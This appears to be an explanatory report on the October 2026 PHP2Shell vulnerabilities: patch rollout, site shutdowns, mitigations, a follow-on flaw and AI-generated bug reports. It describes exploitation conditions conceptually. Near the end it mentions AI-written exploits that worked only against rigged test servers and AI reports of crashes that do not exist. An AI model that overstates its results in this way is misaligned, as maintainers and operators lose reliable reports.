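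Everyone except Windows and Gentoo users had to wait for a distributor to supply the patch. The PHP project publishes ready-made programs for Windows, and users of Gentoo, a Linux distribution, normally compile their own software and had all four versions within an hour.

Geniar tracked the packages through the afternoon by reading the repositories' indexes, and A'râbi recorded when the container images appeared. For the following day, the sources are vendor advisories collected by Kovacs (2026) in *Tech and Security Companies Respond to PHP2Shell Vulnerabilities* and a notice from the image publisher LinuxServer.io, *PHP CVE-2026-109618/109619* (2026). In the table, amd64 is the processor type in most servers, and arm64 is the main alternative.

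| Where operators get PHP | Status of the fix (UTC) | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Ondřej Surý's repository, amd64 | Available by 13:50 on 21 October | Geniar |
| Debian 13 | Available by 13:50 | Geniar |
| Ubuntu, arm64 | Available at 14:03 | Geniar |
| Ubuntu, amd64 | Not yet on the mirrors at 14:40 | Geniar |
| Debian 12 | Not yet available at 14:39 | Geniar |
| Amazon Linux 2023 | Not yet available at 14:39 | Geniar |
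| Remi's repository for Red Hat systems | Not expected on 21 October | Geniar |
| Official Docker images | Published from 15:48 to 16:05 | A'râbi |
| Red Hat | Advisory out by 12:20 on 22 October | Kovacs |
| LinuxServer.io images | All updated by about midday on 22 October (time zone not given) | *PHP CVE-2026-109618/109619* |

Ubuntu's delay was mostly in getting the fix onto its amd64 mirrors, not in building it. Ubuntu published its security notice at 13:56, and the arm64 mirror had the packages seven minutes later. But at 14:40 the amd64 mirrors were still offering a package list from 09:44. The finished files were already on Launchpad, the site where Ubuntu builds its software. Geniar showed readers how to download them by hand, but warned that this skips the signature check.

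Debian and Ubuntu also numbered their fixes differently. Debian 13 moved to the new version, 8.4.27. Ubuntu 24.04 added the security changes to its old version, 8.3.6, which lowers the risk that an urgent update will break a website. Its fixed package is numbered 8.3.6-0ubuntu0.24.04.13, so someone who compares only the "8.3.6" with PHP's announcement will think the server is 30 releases behind.

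An hour after the release, Amazon Linux users still had no package, and an open issue on the project's GitHub page tracked the missing update. Amazon's cloud business had been preparing protections during the embargo, so early notice to a company did not guarantee that all its products would be ready on time. Red Hat's advisory is weak evidence of when its users could install a fix, because Ubuntu published its notice well before most of its users could install one. Some users of Red Hat systems get PHP from a separate repository run by a packager known as Remi. By 10:40 UTC, three hours before the release, it was clear that this repository would not have the fix that day.

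### From a package to a running container

A container image carries its own copy of PHP, so updating the host machine doesn't patch it. Many publishers build their images from the official PHP images on Docker Hub, which are compiled from the released source. The patched official images were ready a little over two hours after ENISA's release time.

Even then, a fresh download could contain the old PHP. Docker uses labels called tags to choose which version of an image to fetch. The tag "php:8.2.35-fpm" refers to an exact version, while "php:8.2-fpm" is supposed to move to the newest 8.2 release. A'râbi found that "php:8.2-fpm" still pointed to the vulnerable 8.2.34 after the fixed image had come out. The equivalent tags for 8.3, 8.4 and 8.5 had already moved.

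Applications add at least one more party to the chain. Speedtest Tracker, a program that measures a home or office internet connection on a schedule, is a good example because its name gives no hint that it uses PHP. Kubisz traced where its recommended image comes from. For the fix to reach someone running it, the following had to happen:

1. PHP's developers released the new source code on the afternoon of 21 October.
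2. Packagers at Alpine Linux, a small distribution that is popular for containers, compiled it and published new PHP packages.
3. LinuxServer.io rebuilt its Speedtest Tracker image with Alpine's package and uploaded the result.
4. The operator downloaded the new image.
5. The operator replaced the running container with one made from that image.

The list does not include Speedtest Tracker's developers. They recommend LinuxServer.io's image in their documentation, so a new version of their program would not have fixed PHP, and they could do little to hurry the people who could fix it.

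About a day after the release, LinuxServer.io announced that it had finished all 22 affected image tags. Speedtest Tracker's may have been ready sooner. Delays add up along the chain, because LinuxServer.io could not install Alpine's fixed package until Alpine published it. An embargo mostly helps Linux distributions, which in this case had the patch in advance and could prepare. Publishers further down the chain generally start at the same time as everyone else, including attackers.

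Other images didn't get the patch automatically. The subscription tracker Wallos builds on the official PHP image, but its developers rebuild their own image only when they update the application. To deliver the patch, they had to publish an update even though nothing in Wallos itself had changed. The network tool phpIPAM doesn't rebuild the images for its numbered versions at all.

Some images no longer had a maintainer. Kubisz found that the image for Organizr, a dashboard for media servers, contained PHP 8.1.26 and dated from December 2023. The most-downloaded image for Cacti, which graphs network traffic, ran PHP 7.2 and dated from May 2021. Fixes from PHP's developers or the distributors would not reach those containers unless someone took over the image or the operator switched to another one.

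Many operators pin container images, meaning they stay on an exact version to avoid unexpected changes, and this could also leave their containers exposed. LinuxServer.io warned that it would not add the fix to its older image versions, so anyone who had pinned one had to move to a newer version of the application to get the repaired PHP.

### What the lost day cost packagers

According to EconoTimes, the PHP Foundation gave the original release time as 14:00 UTC on 22 October, while watchTowr gave it as 15:00. Either way, packagers who had planned to finish overnight on Wednesday had to be ready by Wednesday afternoon instead.

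Debian and Ubuntu each offer one main version of PHP per release. Many operators who need a different one install packages from Ondřej Surý, a Czech programmer who has packaged PHP since version 5. He does this as a volunteer, and his job is director of domain-name-system engineering at the Internet Systems Consortium, a non-profit.

Surý supplies 11 branches of PHP, four of them current and seven that the PHP project no longer supports. Building each one for both processor types on the four Debian and Ubuntu releases that Geniar tracked would produce 11 × 4 × 2 = 88 sets of packages.

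At 12:30 UTC, Surý said that every version he shipped would get the fix, but that not everything would be ready by 14:00. He put amd64 before arm64, which covered most servers soonest, and his amd64 packages for the current branches were out within about 20 minutes of the release. At 14:39, his arm64 users were still waiting. So were people who get his packages through his older channel on Launchpad, although these Launchpad users could add his own repository to get the update.

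With another day, Surý could probably have had most of those packages ready at the agreed time. If so, losing that day left his arm64 and Launchpad users exposed for an extra hour or more, while Cloudflare was counting tens of thousands of attempted attacks. It made very little difference to most of his other users.

The other delays are harder to blame on the earlier date. Ubuntu had finished its packages, and an extra day would not have refreshed a stale list on a mirror. The official Docker images are built from the public source release, so they would have lagged on Thursday too. Remi's repository might have been ready a day later, but the reason for its delay isn't public.

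Surý told *The Atlantic*, in remarks that EconoTimes quotes, that without him "it would take more time; some of them wouldn't have the skills". He was talking about administrators who would otherwise have had to compile PHP themselves, often for many servers. The claim seems fair, because someone with one server and some experience can compile PHP in an afternoon, but doing it for hundreds of machines with different versions and add-ons is much harder.

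The BBC called Surý the man who saved the internet, according to iROZHLAS (2026), the Czech public radio's news site. That is generous, since Debian, Ubuntu and the cloud companies shipped their own fixes. But a large number of sites did depend on him being free on Wednesday afternoon, a day earlier than he had expected. Surý told iROZHLAS that he had felt responsibility towards people, not pressure or stress.

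The attention brought in a little money. Open Collective's *DEB.SURY.ORG*, a donation page for his packaging work, shows individual gifts since October 2026, the largest 7,250 Czech crowns (about €300). Kimai, one of the PHP applications on LinuxServer.io's list, also donated. In *A.I. Has Made It Easy to Brute Force the Internet*, the blogger Heer (2026) expects many more weeks like this one, with volunteers doing much of the work "with little financial support or credit".

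### Fixes for unsupported versions

The PHP security team's source patches for PHP 7.4, 8.0 and 8.1 were meant for people who compile PHP themselves or have no vendor to supply a fix. Operators who had never compiled PHP could do little with them, and the official Docker images for those versions did not include the patches.

Surý also patched older versions. *PHP2Shell Patch* (Esselbach, 2026) lists fixed packages for 8.1, 8.0, 7.4, 7.3, 7.2, 7.1 and 5.6, all free to anyone on a suitable Debian or Ubuntu system. The list omits 7.0, although the article's title refers to every version from 5.6 up. For each abandoned branch, Surý takes the last version that PHP released and repackages it whenever the system around it changes. He has done this 104 times for PHP 5.6. On 21 October he added the security fix to that last version.

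Geniar found a patch for both flaws in the change log of Surý's 7.4 package. Esselbach recommends reading the change log before installing, because a backport can change how PHP behaves, for instance by switching off a feature that a site needs.

Operators could also get fixes from companies that support old software. Ubuntu 22.04 comes with PHP 8.1, which Ubuntu patched along with its newer versions. CloudLinux, which sells an operating system to web hosts, was preparing fixed packages on the morning of the release. Freexian sells long-term support for old PHP versions on Debian and Ubuntu, with Surý's help. Its prices depend on how many machines and how many combinations of PHP version and operating system a customer needs covered.

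Access to a fix therefore depended more on where the operator had got PHP than on how old the version was. A site running PHP 7.4 from Surý's repository needed only a routine update, but one running in a container built on the official PHP 7.4 image needed a new image or someone willing to compile the patched source.

### The estimate that half of systems would get no patch

About an hour and a half after the release, Cisco Talos, the network company Cisco's security research group, published *Two critical RCEs in PHP core* (2026), which estimates that around 50% of PHP systems "will not receive a patch". It calls this an initial estimate based on "open-source intelligence" (publicly available information), but does not name the data, sample size or method.

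Talos also states that no patch exists for PHP 8.1 or older, so the 50% is probably its estimate of the share of systems running those versions. That estimate would be plausible, since *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) also reports that many servers run outdated PHP.

Talos's statement about patches was wrong when published. Esselbach had already reported Surý's backports, and Ubuntu had a fixed PHP 8.1 on its arm64 mirror. The *News Archive* advisory that Talos links to mentions both the security team's source patches and vendors' fixes.

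A better count would be difficult to make from public data. An external scan can often detect PHP's version number, but a backport usually doesn't change it. Surý's patched PHP 8.0 and the vulnerable one are both numbered 8.0.30, so a scan would count both in the half that can't get a patch. The estimate also leaves out systems on supported versions that nobody will update, such as a forgotten container running PHP 8.3.

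The share of systems that stay vulnerable could be above or below 50%, because a fix only helps if somebody installs it. A company with a server still on PHP 5.6 may pay for support, or it may have forgotten the server exists. If Talos counted systems by PHP version, its figure is closer to the share whose owners had to upgrade or get a fix from someone other than the PHP project.

The firewalls that attackers broke into on 23 and 24 October ran PHP 8.0.30. Surý had published a fix for that version two days earlier, but his packages are for Debian and Ubuntu servers, and firewall owners generally have to wait for an update from the manufacturer.

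## What site operators did before and after the patch

Between the leak on Tuesday afternoon and the patch's release at 13:40 UTC on Wednesday, site operators knew that PHP had two critical flaws but had no fix to install. Some kept their sites running and waited, some used partial defences, and others took their sites offline. The resulting outages are the clearest harm the leak caused, since nobody has publicly linked it to a break-in. Under the original plan, the fix would have been ready when most operators learned the details.

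### What governments advised, and when

Dozens of government agencies issued warnings on Tuesday evening and early Wednesday, according to *Hundreds of websites taken offline as concern grows over two PHP vulnerabilities* (Greig, 2026). The Australian Signals Directorate posted its warning at 03:56 UTC, judging by the ID of the post on X, and a Japanese warning followed at 10:06.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advised organisations to list every system that ran PHP, starting with internet-facing ones, and to watch them for malicious activity. The NCSC's *Critical security issue affecting PHP* said that anyone who could not fix a system immediately should consider taking it offline. CERT-EU, which handles cyberattacks on EU institutions, gave similar advice by Wednesday morning. It suggested "isolating internet-facing applications from public networks" where immediate patching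 was not feasible, as quoted by Poireault. Isolating an application is less drastic than switching it off, because employees can still reach it from inside the organisation.

Nobody could patch before the release, so both notices, taken literally, meant that every PHP site should consider closing. The agencies may have meant only organisations that would need a long time to update once the fix arrived. Operators had to choose between these readings, which may be one reason countries reacted so differently.

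The Dutch authorities were more direct. The Dutch NCSC, a separate agency with the same initials, had heard about the flaws from an international partner, according to a ministerial letter in 1848.nl's *Kwetsbaarheden in Hypertext Preprocessor (PHP)* (2026). In *Antwoord op vragen van het lid Kathmann over het offline halen* (2026), the justice minister, Van Weel, told parliament that the agency had advised organisations to consider taking their systems offline and to put safety and the continuity of critical processes first.

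Many Dutch organisations closed their sites. The security expert Bert Hubert told the newspaper *de Volkskrant* that Dutch officials had begun gathering information on Tuesday night. He credits close links between security specialists, journalists and decision-makers, according to an account of the interview in MoveTheNeedle.news' *PHP security flaws force a global reckoning over website shutdowns* (2026). A recent cyberattack affecting the supermarket chain Albert Heijn had also made people more alert. These explanations are plausible, but nobody has tested them against what happened in other countries.

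Once the fix was out, the US National Security Agency told organisations to install it, and to take a system offline if they could not do so immediately. Rijo had reported this by 17:07 UTC. Britain's NCSC told operators who could not update to try the temporary mitigations from PHP's developers first, and to consider going offline only if those were impossible or would take too long. This was more useful than the earlier advice because operators could now compare an outage with a specific alternative.

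### Who went offline

Several organisations announced outages in posts on X hours before the fix came out. The times below come from the IDs of the posts Greig links to, and a service may have gone offline before the post.

| Time of post on 21 October (UTC) | Organisation | Time before the release |
|---|---|---|
| 05:44 | OBS Project, which makes video recording software | 7 hours 56 minutes |
| 06:16 | Nintendo | 7 hours 24 minutes |
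| 09:50 | Charité, a Berlin hospital | 3 hours 50 minutes |
| 10:30 | CNIL, France's data protection authority | 3 hours 10 minutes |
| 12:05 | Oh Dear, a website-monitoring company | 1 hour 35 minutes |

The Finnish government, Edinburgh's city council and government bodies in Canada also closed sites that day, according to *Government websites in the EU and Canada taken offline over PHP vulnerability* (Washenko, 2026).

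The closures are hard to count exactly because many sites gave no reason. Dagblad010's *Website Tweede Kamer uit voorzorg offline om kwetsbaarheden PHP* (2026) reports that several Dutch sites said only that they were down "for maintenance". The art platform DeviantArt also announced maintenance without an explanation, while the Dutch scouting association openly blamed PHP. Some of these outages may have had nothing to do with PHP, and other closures went unreported.

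More than a hundred Dutch municipalities, provinces and water authorities publish official documents through the service NotuBiz. The company behind it switched the service off as a precaution on Wednesday morning, despite having no sign of a breach, according to Hart van Nederland's *Digitale systemen van overheden en hoger onderwijs uit voorzorg offline* (2026).

### Logius and Rijkswaterstaat

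Logius is the Dutch government agency that runs DigiD, the login for public services, and MijnOverheid, a portal where residents can see their personal data and arrange government business. *Government websites taken offline over hacking vulnerabilities* (Gore-Langton, 2026) listed both sites as offline at 11:13 UTC. *Website DigiD weer toegankelijk* (Nieuws.nl, 2026) reported that DigiD's website was back by 18:43, after most of the day offline, but that some of Logius's other sites were still down.

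DigiD may have stayed offline for up to five hours after PHP released the fix. Logius had to obtain the patched version, install it and check that its services still worked. Prime Minister Rob Jetten said that DigiD and MijnOverheid would return as soon as it was safe, so the government evidently accepted a longer outage to be more certain that the services were safe.

Rijkswaterstaat manages the country's main roads and waterways. Dagblad010's *Diverse websites weer online na beveiligingslek in PHP* (2026) reports that drivers could not consult the full overview of current traffic while its website was down. Greig cites a Rijkswaterstaat post as an example of the closures, and the post's ID dates it to 14:52 UTC, more than an hour after the patch's release. The Dagblad010 article describes the site as working again while DigiD was still down, so Rijkswaterstaat must have restored it by 18:43.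 If the post announced the closure or said that it was continuing, the site was down for at least some time after the patch was available.

News reports describe the services lost during these outages rather than the financial losses. The most serious example concerns Stichting Ambulance Wens, a Dutch charity that takes terminally ill people to places they want to see one last time. Its website was back by about 19:00 local time, but staff still could not open the digital schedule that held details of the latest wishes, a problem that a count of restored websites would miss.

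### Wikimedia

Wikipedia runs on MediaWiki, which is written in PHP. *PHP2Shell漏洞衝擊 維基媒體預防性下線部分系統、Wikipedia一度無法存取* (阿利恩 Alion, 2026) reports that the Wikimedia Foundation told *Newsweek* the PHP2Shell flaws affected all its PHP-based systems, and told the BBC it had shut down several of them as a precaution until it could patch them safely.

The foundation took supporting services offline and warned that its wikis might also have outages, according to EconoTimes' *PHP Patches Two Critical Flaws Found Through AI-Assisted Research* (2026). It evidently tried to keep the encyclopedia running and confine most of the disruption to other services. Some volunteer-supported services could stay down longer because their owners had to apply the updates themselves.

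Some readers had trouble reaching Wikipedia. US users sent the outage tracker Downdetector 3,195 reports at 15:35 UTC, about two hours after the release, according to EconoTimes' *Wikipedia Outage Reports Top 3,000 During Wikimedia Security Work* (2026). Alion attributes the trouble to the precautionary shutdown, but the foundation did not link the two. The patching could also have caused it, since restarting PHP across a large group of servers can interrupt requests. Wikimedia marked the maintenance as complete on its status page at 00:30 UTC on 22 October, nearly eleven hours after the release.

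A small operator could move faster because it had little to coordinate. At MoveTheNeedle.news, the business news site that wrote about Hubert's interview, one IT specialist was in charge of both the website and the system its staff use to edit it. Visitors saw a "503 Service Unavailable" message on Wednesday afternoon because the specialist had shut down both systems, which were restored after the update was installed.

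### Whether closing was sensible

Closing a site protects it only if it stays closed while attackers could break in. For example, an operator that loses €1,000 for every hour offline would lose €6,000 by closing for six hours. If a break-in would cost €1 million, closing is worthwhile when the chance of a break-in during those hours is above 0.6%. If it would cost €100 million, the threshold falls to 0.006%.

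The amounts are invented, but the calculation supports the decision to close DigiD. A break-in at a national login service could do enormous damage, so even a very small chance of one justified a day of inconvenience. The calculation also supports closing a football club's website for a morning, because the outage does little harm. The decision was hardest for operators like Charité and Rijkswaterstaat, whose visitors might urgently need information.

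Attack traffic rose sharply after the patch's release, when everyone could study the fix. An operator who stayed online until 13:40 and then closed until the patch was running would have avoided the busiest period with a much shorter outage. Many did the opposite and spent the morning offline, before there was anything to install. This was still reasonable for the most valuable targets, because nobody could rule out that attackers already had a working exploit. Ordinary sites would probably have done better to go offline between the release and their own update.

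When the Dutch NCSC closed its own website, it limited the damage by leaving a simple page at the usual address. *Onze website is tijdelijk niet beschikbaar* ("Our website is temporarily unavailable") directed visitors to the NCSC's advisories and to pages on GitHub and LinkedIn. A plain web page doesn't need PHP, so an operator can keep urgent information online while the rest of the site is closed. However, the operator has to prepare the page in advance or build it during the emergency.

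### Stopgaps

Before the release, people suggested switching off session upload progress, a PHP feature that lets a website show how much of a file has arrived. When an upload includes a particular form field, PHP stores the progress in the visitor's session, the data it keeps between requests. It does this while still receiving the upload, before it runs the site's own code. The feature is on by default, so a stranger can trigger it on a site that has never used it.

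An operator can disable PHP's upload progress feature by changing one setting and reloading PHP. Uploads still work, but a progress bar that relies on the feature stops moving. Many sites measure progress in the visitor's browser instead and would be unaffected.

The change closes one convenient route to the out-of-memory flaw, but an attacker can make PHP run out of memory in other ways. It also doesn't protect against weaknesses that an attacker can reach through the site's own code, as in the attacks on PHP-FPM. The change was still worth making on Tuesday night because it had almost no downside for most sites, but there was a danger that operators who made it might then postpone the update.

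Firewall rules offered broader protection and required less work from site operators. *Widespread PHP Flaw May Cause Many Site Outages Today* (Krebs, 2026) reports that Cloudflare switched on its rules at 03:02 UTC on Wednesday, more than ten hours before the release. The company's count of attempts before the release covers about ten hours, probably because it could not count matching requests until the rules were on. The count therefore does not show whether attempts on Cloudflare's customers began at 03:02 or earlier.

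A filter protects only the traffic that passes through it, so an attacker who knows a server's real address can bypass the filter if the server accepts direct connections. Internal tools often have no filter in front of them. Filter rules also had to identify attacks by the size and structure of requests, so a rule strict enough to stop every attack would also block some genuine large uploads and long forms.

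### Finding PHP and confirming the fix

Once the fix was available, operators first had to find out which of their systems ran PHP. InfoQ describes them spending the day on this, then on where to get the package and how to check that it had been installed. Joviane Jardim, a researcher at the security company Detectify, told Greig that anyone who already knew where all their PHP was running faced "an afternoon of updates". The greater danger was in forgotten systems, such as an old marketing site, a hosting control panel or a device with PHP built in.

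Britain's NCSC warned operators to check appliances and services that come with PHP inside, many of which a search of their own web servers would miss. The Dutch NCSC began compiling a public inventory of PHP-based products to show which were vulnerable. This helps because a product's buyer may have no way to look inside it. But an inventory takes time to compile, and a product missing from an unfinished list isn't necessarily safe.

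For containers, A'râbi recommends checking each image's PHP version and its package inventory, the list of software it contains. A vulnerability scanner, which compares installed software with a database of known flaws, was less reliable on the first day. A vulnerable image would pass the scan if the database had not yet been updated after the PHP announcement. Later, a scanner could wrongly flag a server that already had a backport.

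Installing the fix could also appear to work when it had not. Docker saves the results of earlier builds, so rebuilding an application's image can reuse the old copy of PHP. A'râbi's instructions make Docker download the base image again and ignore the saved results. The operator must then replace the running container and check the PHP version inside the new one.

Ordinary servers have similar problems. An update replaces PHP's files on disk, but a running process keeps using the old code in memory until it restarts. Many packages restart PHP automatically, but anyone who compiled it by hand has to restart it themselves. A server can also have several versions of PHP installed, so the usual version command may report the one used for maintenance scripts rather than the one that serves the website.

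A'râbi also offers a prompt for people who want an AI coding agent to look for PHP in their projects. The prompt forbids the agent to deploy anything without approval or to claim success without checking the running version or the vendor's patch status. This precaution is sensible because many AI-written exploits had worked only against rigged test servers.

Even a verified update did not remove a web shell that an attacker had already installed. The attacker could keep using it, so operators of exposed servers also had to look for unfamiliar files and commands.

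### How many servers were exposed

Greig reports that VirusTotal, a Google service that checks files and web addresses for malware, identified 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP. At least 758,000, or about 15%, disclosed an end-of-life version. Another 85,000, or under 2%, were running the latest releases available before the emergency fix.

The releases the 85,000 were running also contained the flaws. Before the patch came out, an operator who had installed every update was no better protected against PHP2Shell than one who was a few months behind. Once it was out, the up-to-date operator could install it more easily, with a small, routine update.

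The 5.1 million figure counts addresses that visibly use PHP, not servers that an attacker could take over. One address can serve thousands of small websites at a hosting company, or belong to a filtering service that stands in front of many servers. The way a server runs PHP also affects how easily an attacker can exploit the flaws. In other respects the figure is too low, because it omits servers that hide their use of PHP and those on internal networks.

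The 758,000 figure is equally uncertain. It counts only addresses that reveal their PHP version, so the true number of old installations could be much higher. But it would also include any old version with a backported fix.

Other estimates of the share of PHP installations on old versions are much higher than VirusTotal's 15%. Jardim put it at roughly half of PHP websites, close to Cisco Talos's figure. *Verouderde software bij de overheid naar aanleiding van het PHP-lek*, by the Dutch member of parliament El Boujdaini (2026), cited a report that 60% to 70% of PHP servers ran versions older than the four that PHP had repaired. VirusTotal's lower share is consistent with these estimates because its total includes addresses that hide their version, none of which it counts as old installations.

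### How quickly sites patched

The best public evidence on patching comes from the Dutch radio station BNR, which checked more than 900 municipal websites. Two days after the release, over 50 of them (about 6%) were possibly still vulnerable, according to *Tientallen gemeentelijke websites nog kwetsbaar na groot PHP-lek* (Hartholt, 2026). Some ministry and provincial websites were also possibly at risk.

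The other 94% had not necessarily patched within two days. Some may not use PHP at all, and BNR did not publish a matching count from before the release. Its result for the flagged sites is also uncertain. Dagblad010's *Tientallen overheidssites kwetsbaar voor aanvallen door oude PHP* (2026) describes the check as a simulation with a tool from Assetnote, but also says the sites were vulnerable because they ran old PHP. If the tool only read version numbers, it could have flagged sites that already had a backported fix. BNR got almost the same result with a second scanner, Nuclei, which makes a fault in one tool less likely but does not rule out this error if both relied on the version number.

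Almost all of the flagged sites were side sites about subjects such as asylum, sustainability subsidies and tourism, rather than a government body's main website. This fits Jardim's warning about forgotten servers and suggests that Dutch public bodies dealt with their best-known sites first. A tourism site may hold little sensitive data, but an attacker could use it to reach more important systems that share its server or passwords.

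## Later flaws, an incomplete fix and changes at PHP

On 23 October, two days after the PHP2Shell fix came out, PHP's developers themselves announced another flaw that could let an attacker run code on a server. They had no patch ready, according to Security NEXT's *「PHP」にあらたな脆弱性、対象環境は限定的* (2026). They planned to fix the flaw in a regular release due on 19 November, and until then the official defence was to change a setting.

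### A flaw published before its patch

CVE-2026-115560 involves session upload progress, the feature that some operators had already switched off because of PHP2Shell. The flaw comes from a mix-up between two ways of storing a visitor's session and, unlike PHP2Shell, does not corrupt memory.

PHP can save session data in several formats. In the format called "php", a vertical bar separates each item's name from its value. In "php_serialize", the whole session is one block of text and a vertical bar has no special meaning. Trouble can arise if PHP saves a session in one format and reads it in the other. PHP's notice, quoted in Slashdot's *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (2026), gives three conditions for an attack:

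1. The site's configuration sets the format to php_serialize or to a third format, php_binary.
2. The application switches to the php format while handling a request, before it opens the session.
3. Session upload progress is switched on.

An attacker could exploit such a site by uploading a file and hiding a vertical bar, followed by crafted data, in the details PHP records about the upload. PHP saves these details before the application's code runs, so it uses the configured format, in which the bar is harmless. When the application switches formats and opens the session, PHP treats the bar as a separator and reads the attacker's data as a stored value. That value can describe an object, which is data with program code attached. If the application contains suitable code, recreating the object can run the attacker's commands on the server. Security specialists call this object injection.

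PHP's developers decided that the flaw could wait because few sites would meet all three conditions. Volker Dusch of the PHP Foundation told Barnes that it was minor compared with PHP2Shell. Operators could also block this attack completely by switching off upload progress, which closes only one route to PHP2Shell. Those who had done so on 21 October didn't need to do anything more.

An emergency release would also have required distributors to rebuild and retest every package in the week they were delivering the PHP2Shell fix, and operators to install a second urgent update.

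The developers probably published the flaw early so operators could change the setting. Keeping it secret until November would also have been difficult, because the PHP2Shell advisory had just drawn attention to the same feature. But their notice helped attackers far more than petecooper's post on Hacker News had. It described exactly which setups were vulnerable, 27 days before the planned patch. An attacker could search open-source code for applications that switched session formats, then look for sites running them.

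Posts collected in Intruder's *CVE-2026-115560* show that France's national response team, CERT-FR, added the flaw to its PHP alert on 26 October. By the next day, the security product Imunify360 had a firewall rule that blocked the attack, and the maker of EasyDCIM, a data-centre management program, had found that its product was unaffected.

### How a minor flaw can be critical

The first descriptions of the flaw differed. Taylor (2026), in *Turn Off PHP Session Upload Progress*, called PHP's notice an "informational advisory". Three days later, Muncaster (2026), in *PHP Publishes Mitigation Advice for New RCE Flaw*, described the flaw as critical but reported PHP's view that it was unlikely to affect most installations. Arghire (2026), in *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*, expected the critical updates due in November to include the fix.

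Both descriptions can be accurate, because severity ratings mainly measure what happens if an attack succeeds. Under CVSS 4.0, a flaw that gives a stranger on the internet full control of the vulnerable program, but doesn't harm other systems, scores 9.3. If the attack works only under special conditions, the score falls to 9.2, which is still critical. Scorers don't consider how many servers meet those conditions, so a flaw that affects ten sites can score the same as one that affects ten million.

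PHP's developers based their decision to wait on the number of sites at risk and the available defence, neither of which the score measures. Waiting was reasonable for most users, but worse for the few operators who ran a vulnerable application and never saw the notice advising them to edit a configuration file. A routine update might have reached them.

Fadilpašić (2026) wrote in the headline of *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug* that the flaw was "not getting an emergency patch this time". Security NEXT, however, treats it as a separate flaw. If it is another PHP2Shell bug, the lack of an emergency patch sounds like neglect.

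### The November releases

PHP's security team gave notice on 18 November that it would publish security fixes the next day between 14:00 and 14:30 UTC. The Japanese software news site 窓の杜 covered the notice at 22:53 UTC in *「PHP」に再び“致命的”な脆弱性、日本時間19日夜にセキュリティリリースへ* (2026), so operators had at least 15 hours' warning, about as long as in October. But this time the fixes came out on the regular release date, so operators could have planned for an update that day even without the notice.

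The new versions, 8.5.13, 8.4.28, 8.3.37 and 8.2.36, arrived as announced and fixed 17 flaws, according to 窓の杜's *「PHP」で17件の脆弱性に対処、認証不要のリモートコード実行につながる“致命的”なものも* (2026). Seyfferth (2026) reported the same afternoon in *PHP schließt sieben kritische Sicherheitslücken* that seven of the 17 were critical. That day the developers also released PHP 8.6.0, the first full version of the new branch.

One of the critical flaws was in PHP-FPM, according to AiSeek's *PHP fixes 18 vulnerabilities, including critical PHP-FPM flaw with CVSS 9.2* (2026), a machine-written summary of press reports. The flaw allowed request smuggling, in which two programs place the boundary between requests differently. An attacker can use the mismatch to slip in a second request that the web server never checked. AiSeek says this could lead to remote code execution, but only in certain setups where the web server reuses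 its connections to PHP-FPM.

A less severe flaw had been in PHP for many years. When PHP code opened an encrypted connection, PHP checked for the "s" in "https" but recognised only the lowercase letter. PHP could therefore send passwords and other data unencrypted to an address beginning "HTTPS://". AiSeek dates this mistake to PHP 5.2.0 and a related mistake, which involved redirects, to PHP 4.3.0.

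November's release fixed more critical flaws than October's but was probably less urgent for most sites. In *PHP 19 November 2026 Security Releases*, Phil Taylor (2026) explains that WordPress and Joomla sites with default settings were not exposed to the seven critical flaws, though he still advises updating. In October, by contrast, Wiz ran code on both programs without logging in.

The November update still caused some outages. AiSeek reports that Japan's National Tax Agency, Higo Bank and the games company Cygames suspended some services for emergency maintenance. Some of October's disruption would therefore probably have happened without the leak.

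### What the October repair had missed

Arghire (2026) reported in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* that one of the seven critical flaws existed because the October fix for PHP2Shell was incomplete. Even servers that received that fix within minutes of its release therefore had a related hole for 29 days.

The October changelog summarizes the fix as "Avoid state corruption via bailout", according to The Dev Dispatch's *PHP 8.5.12 veröffentlicht* (2026). A bailout is the jump PHP makes out of running code after a fatal error, and the developers had to make it safe wherever it could happen. The fix was incomplete, so at least one dangerous case presumably remained.

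It is less clear which case that was. PHP's November changelog lists a use-after-free flaw, CVE-2026-129474, that can lead to remote code execution. It occurs when PHP builds a backtrace (a list of the function calls in progress) involving "magic methods", which PHP calls automatically in certain situations. Errors often produce backtraces, and one of the PHP2Shell flaws was also a use-after-free. But many unrelated bugs are use-after-frees, and the changelog entry does not link this one to the October fix.

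The leak is unlikely to have caused the omission. It brought the release forward by only one day, and by then distributors were already building packages from the code. Nothing suggests that anyone was close to finding the missed case, though someone might have found it on that last day.

The difficulty of the repair better explains the omission. Dusch had warned about this kind of omission, and only a few people knew the engine well enough to catch it.

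The embargo may also have contributed, because it limited who could review the patch. Once the patch was public, anyone could look for places where the developers had not applied it. Nobody has said publicly how the missed case was found, but outsiders had four weeks to examine the patch and a good chance of finding it.

### The load of AI-generated reports

The PHP project, whose members repaired PHP2Shell, also receives far more security reports than it used to. Daubois attributes the increase to AI tools, which have made reports much easier to write. Between 1 July and mid-October, the security team counted 15 CVEs and 106 closed reports, which together come to about eight reports a week, with roughly one in eight leading to a CVE. These figures exclude the backlog, whose size Daubois doesn't give.

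Bad reports take nearly as much work as good ones. Daubois writes that ruling out a crash that exists only in a model's output takes the team as long as confirming a real bug. Some reports came from fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of odd inputs, which ran PHP in ways no real site does.

The team still accepts reports from people who used AI to find the problem or write it up. It asks senders to reproduce the problem on a PHP build, check it against the project's list of things that don't count as vulnerabilities, understand what they are sending, and avoid long, dramatic reports. These rules move some of the checking to senders, which is fair because they know how they found the problem. The rules will not stop careless senders, and someone on the team still has to read their reports before closing them.

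The team also uses AI to check reports. Its tool is Daybreak Red, a restricted OpenAI service for approved defenders, which can follow a proof of concept through PHP's engine. People still make every final decision, so the number of qualified people limits how fast the team can work.

The November release fixed 17 flaws in one day, more than the team had published in the three and a half months that Daubois counted. Other projects have seen similar surges. EconoTimes' *AI-Assisted PHP Research Uncovers Flaws as Maintainers Triage Reports* (2026) reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026 and found 271 of them with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Google fixed 1,072 bugs in two versions of Chrome, more than in the previous 23 combined. Both organisations have far larger engineering staffs than PHP.

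### What PHP has changed and what it has promised

The clearest changes at PHP are in staffing. Besides Dusch and Daubois, the PHP Foundation hired Daniel Scherzer in September to work on hardening, which means making software sturdier even where nobody has found a vulnerability. Daubois says that some of the reports the team closes because they don't describe a vulnerability still lead to hardening work.

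All these appointments came before the leak, and all but Scherzer's came before Calif reported its attack in August. They helped PHP handle the crisis but were not a response to it.

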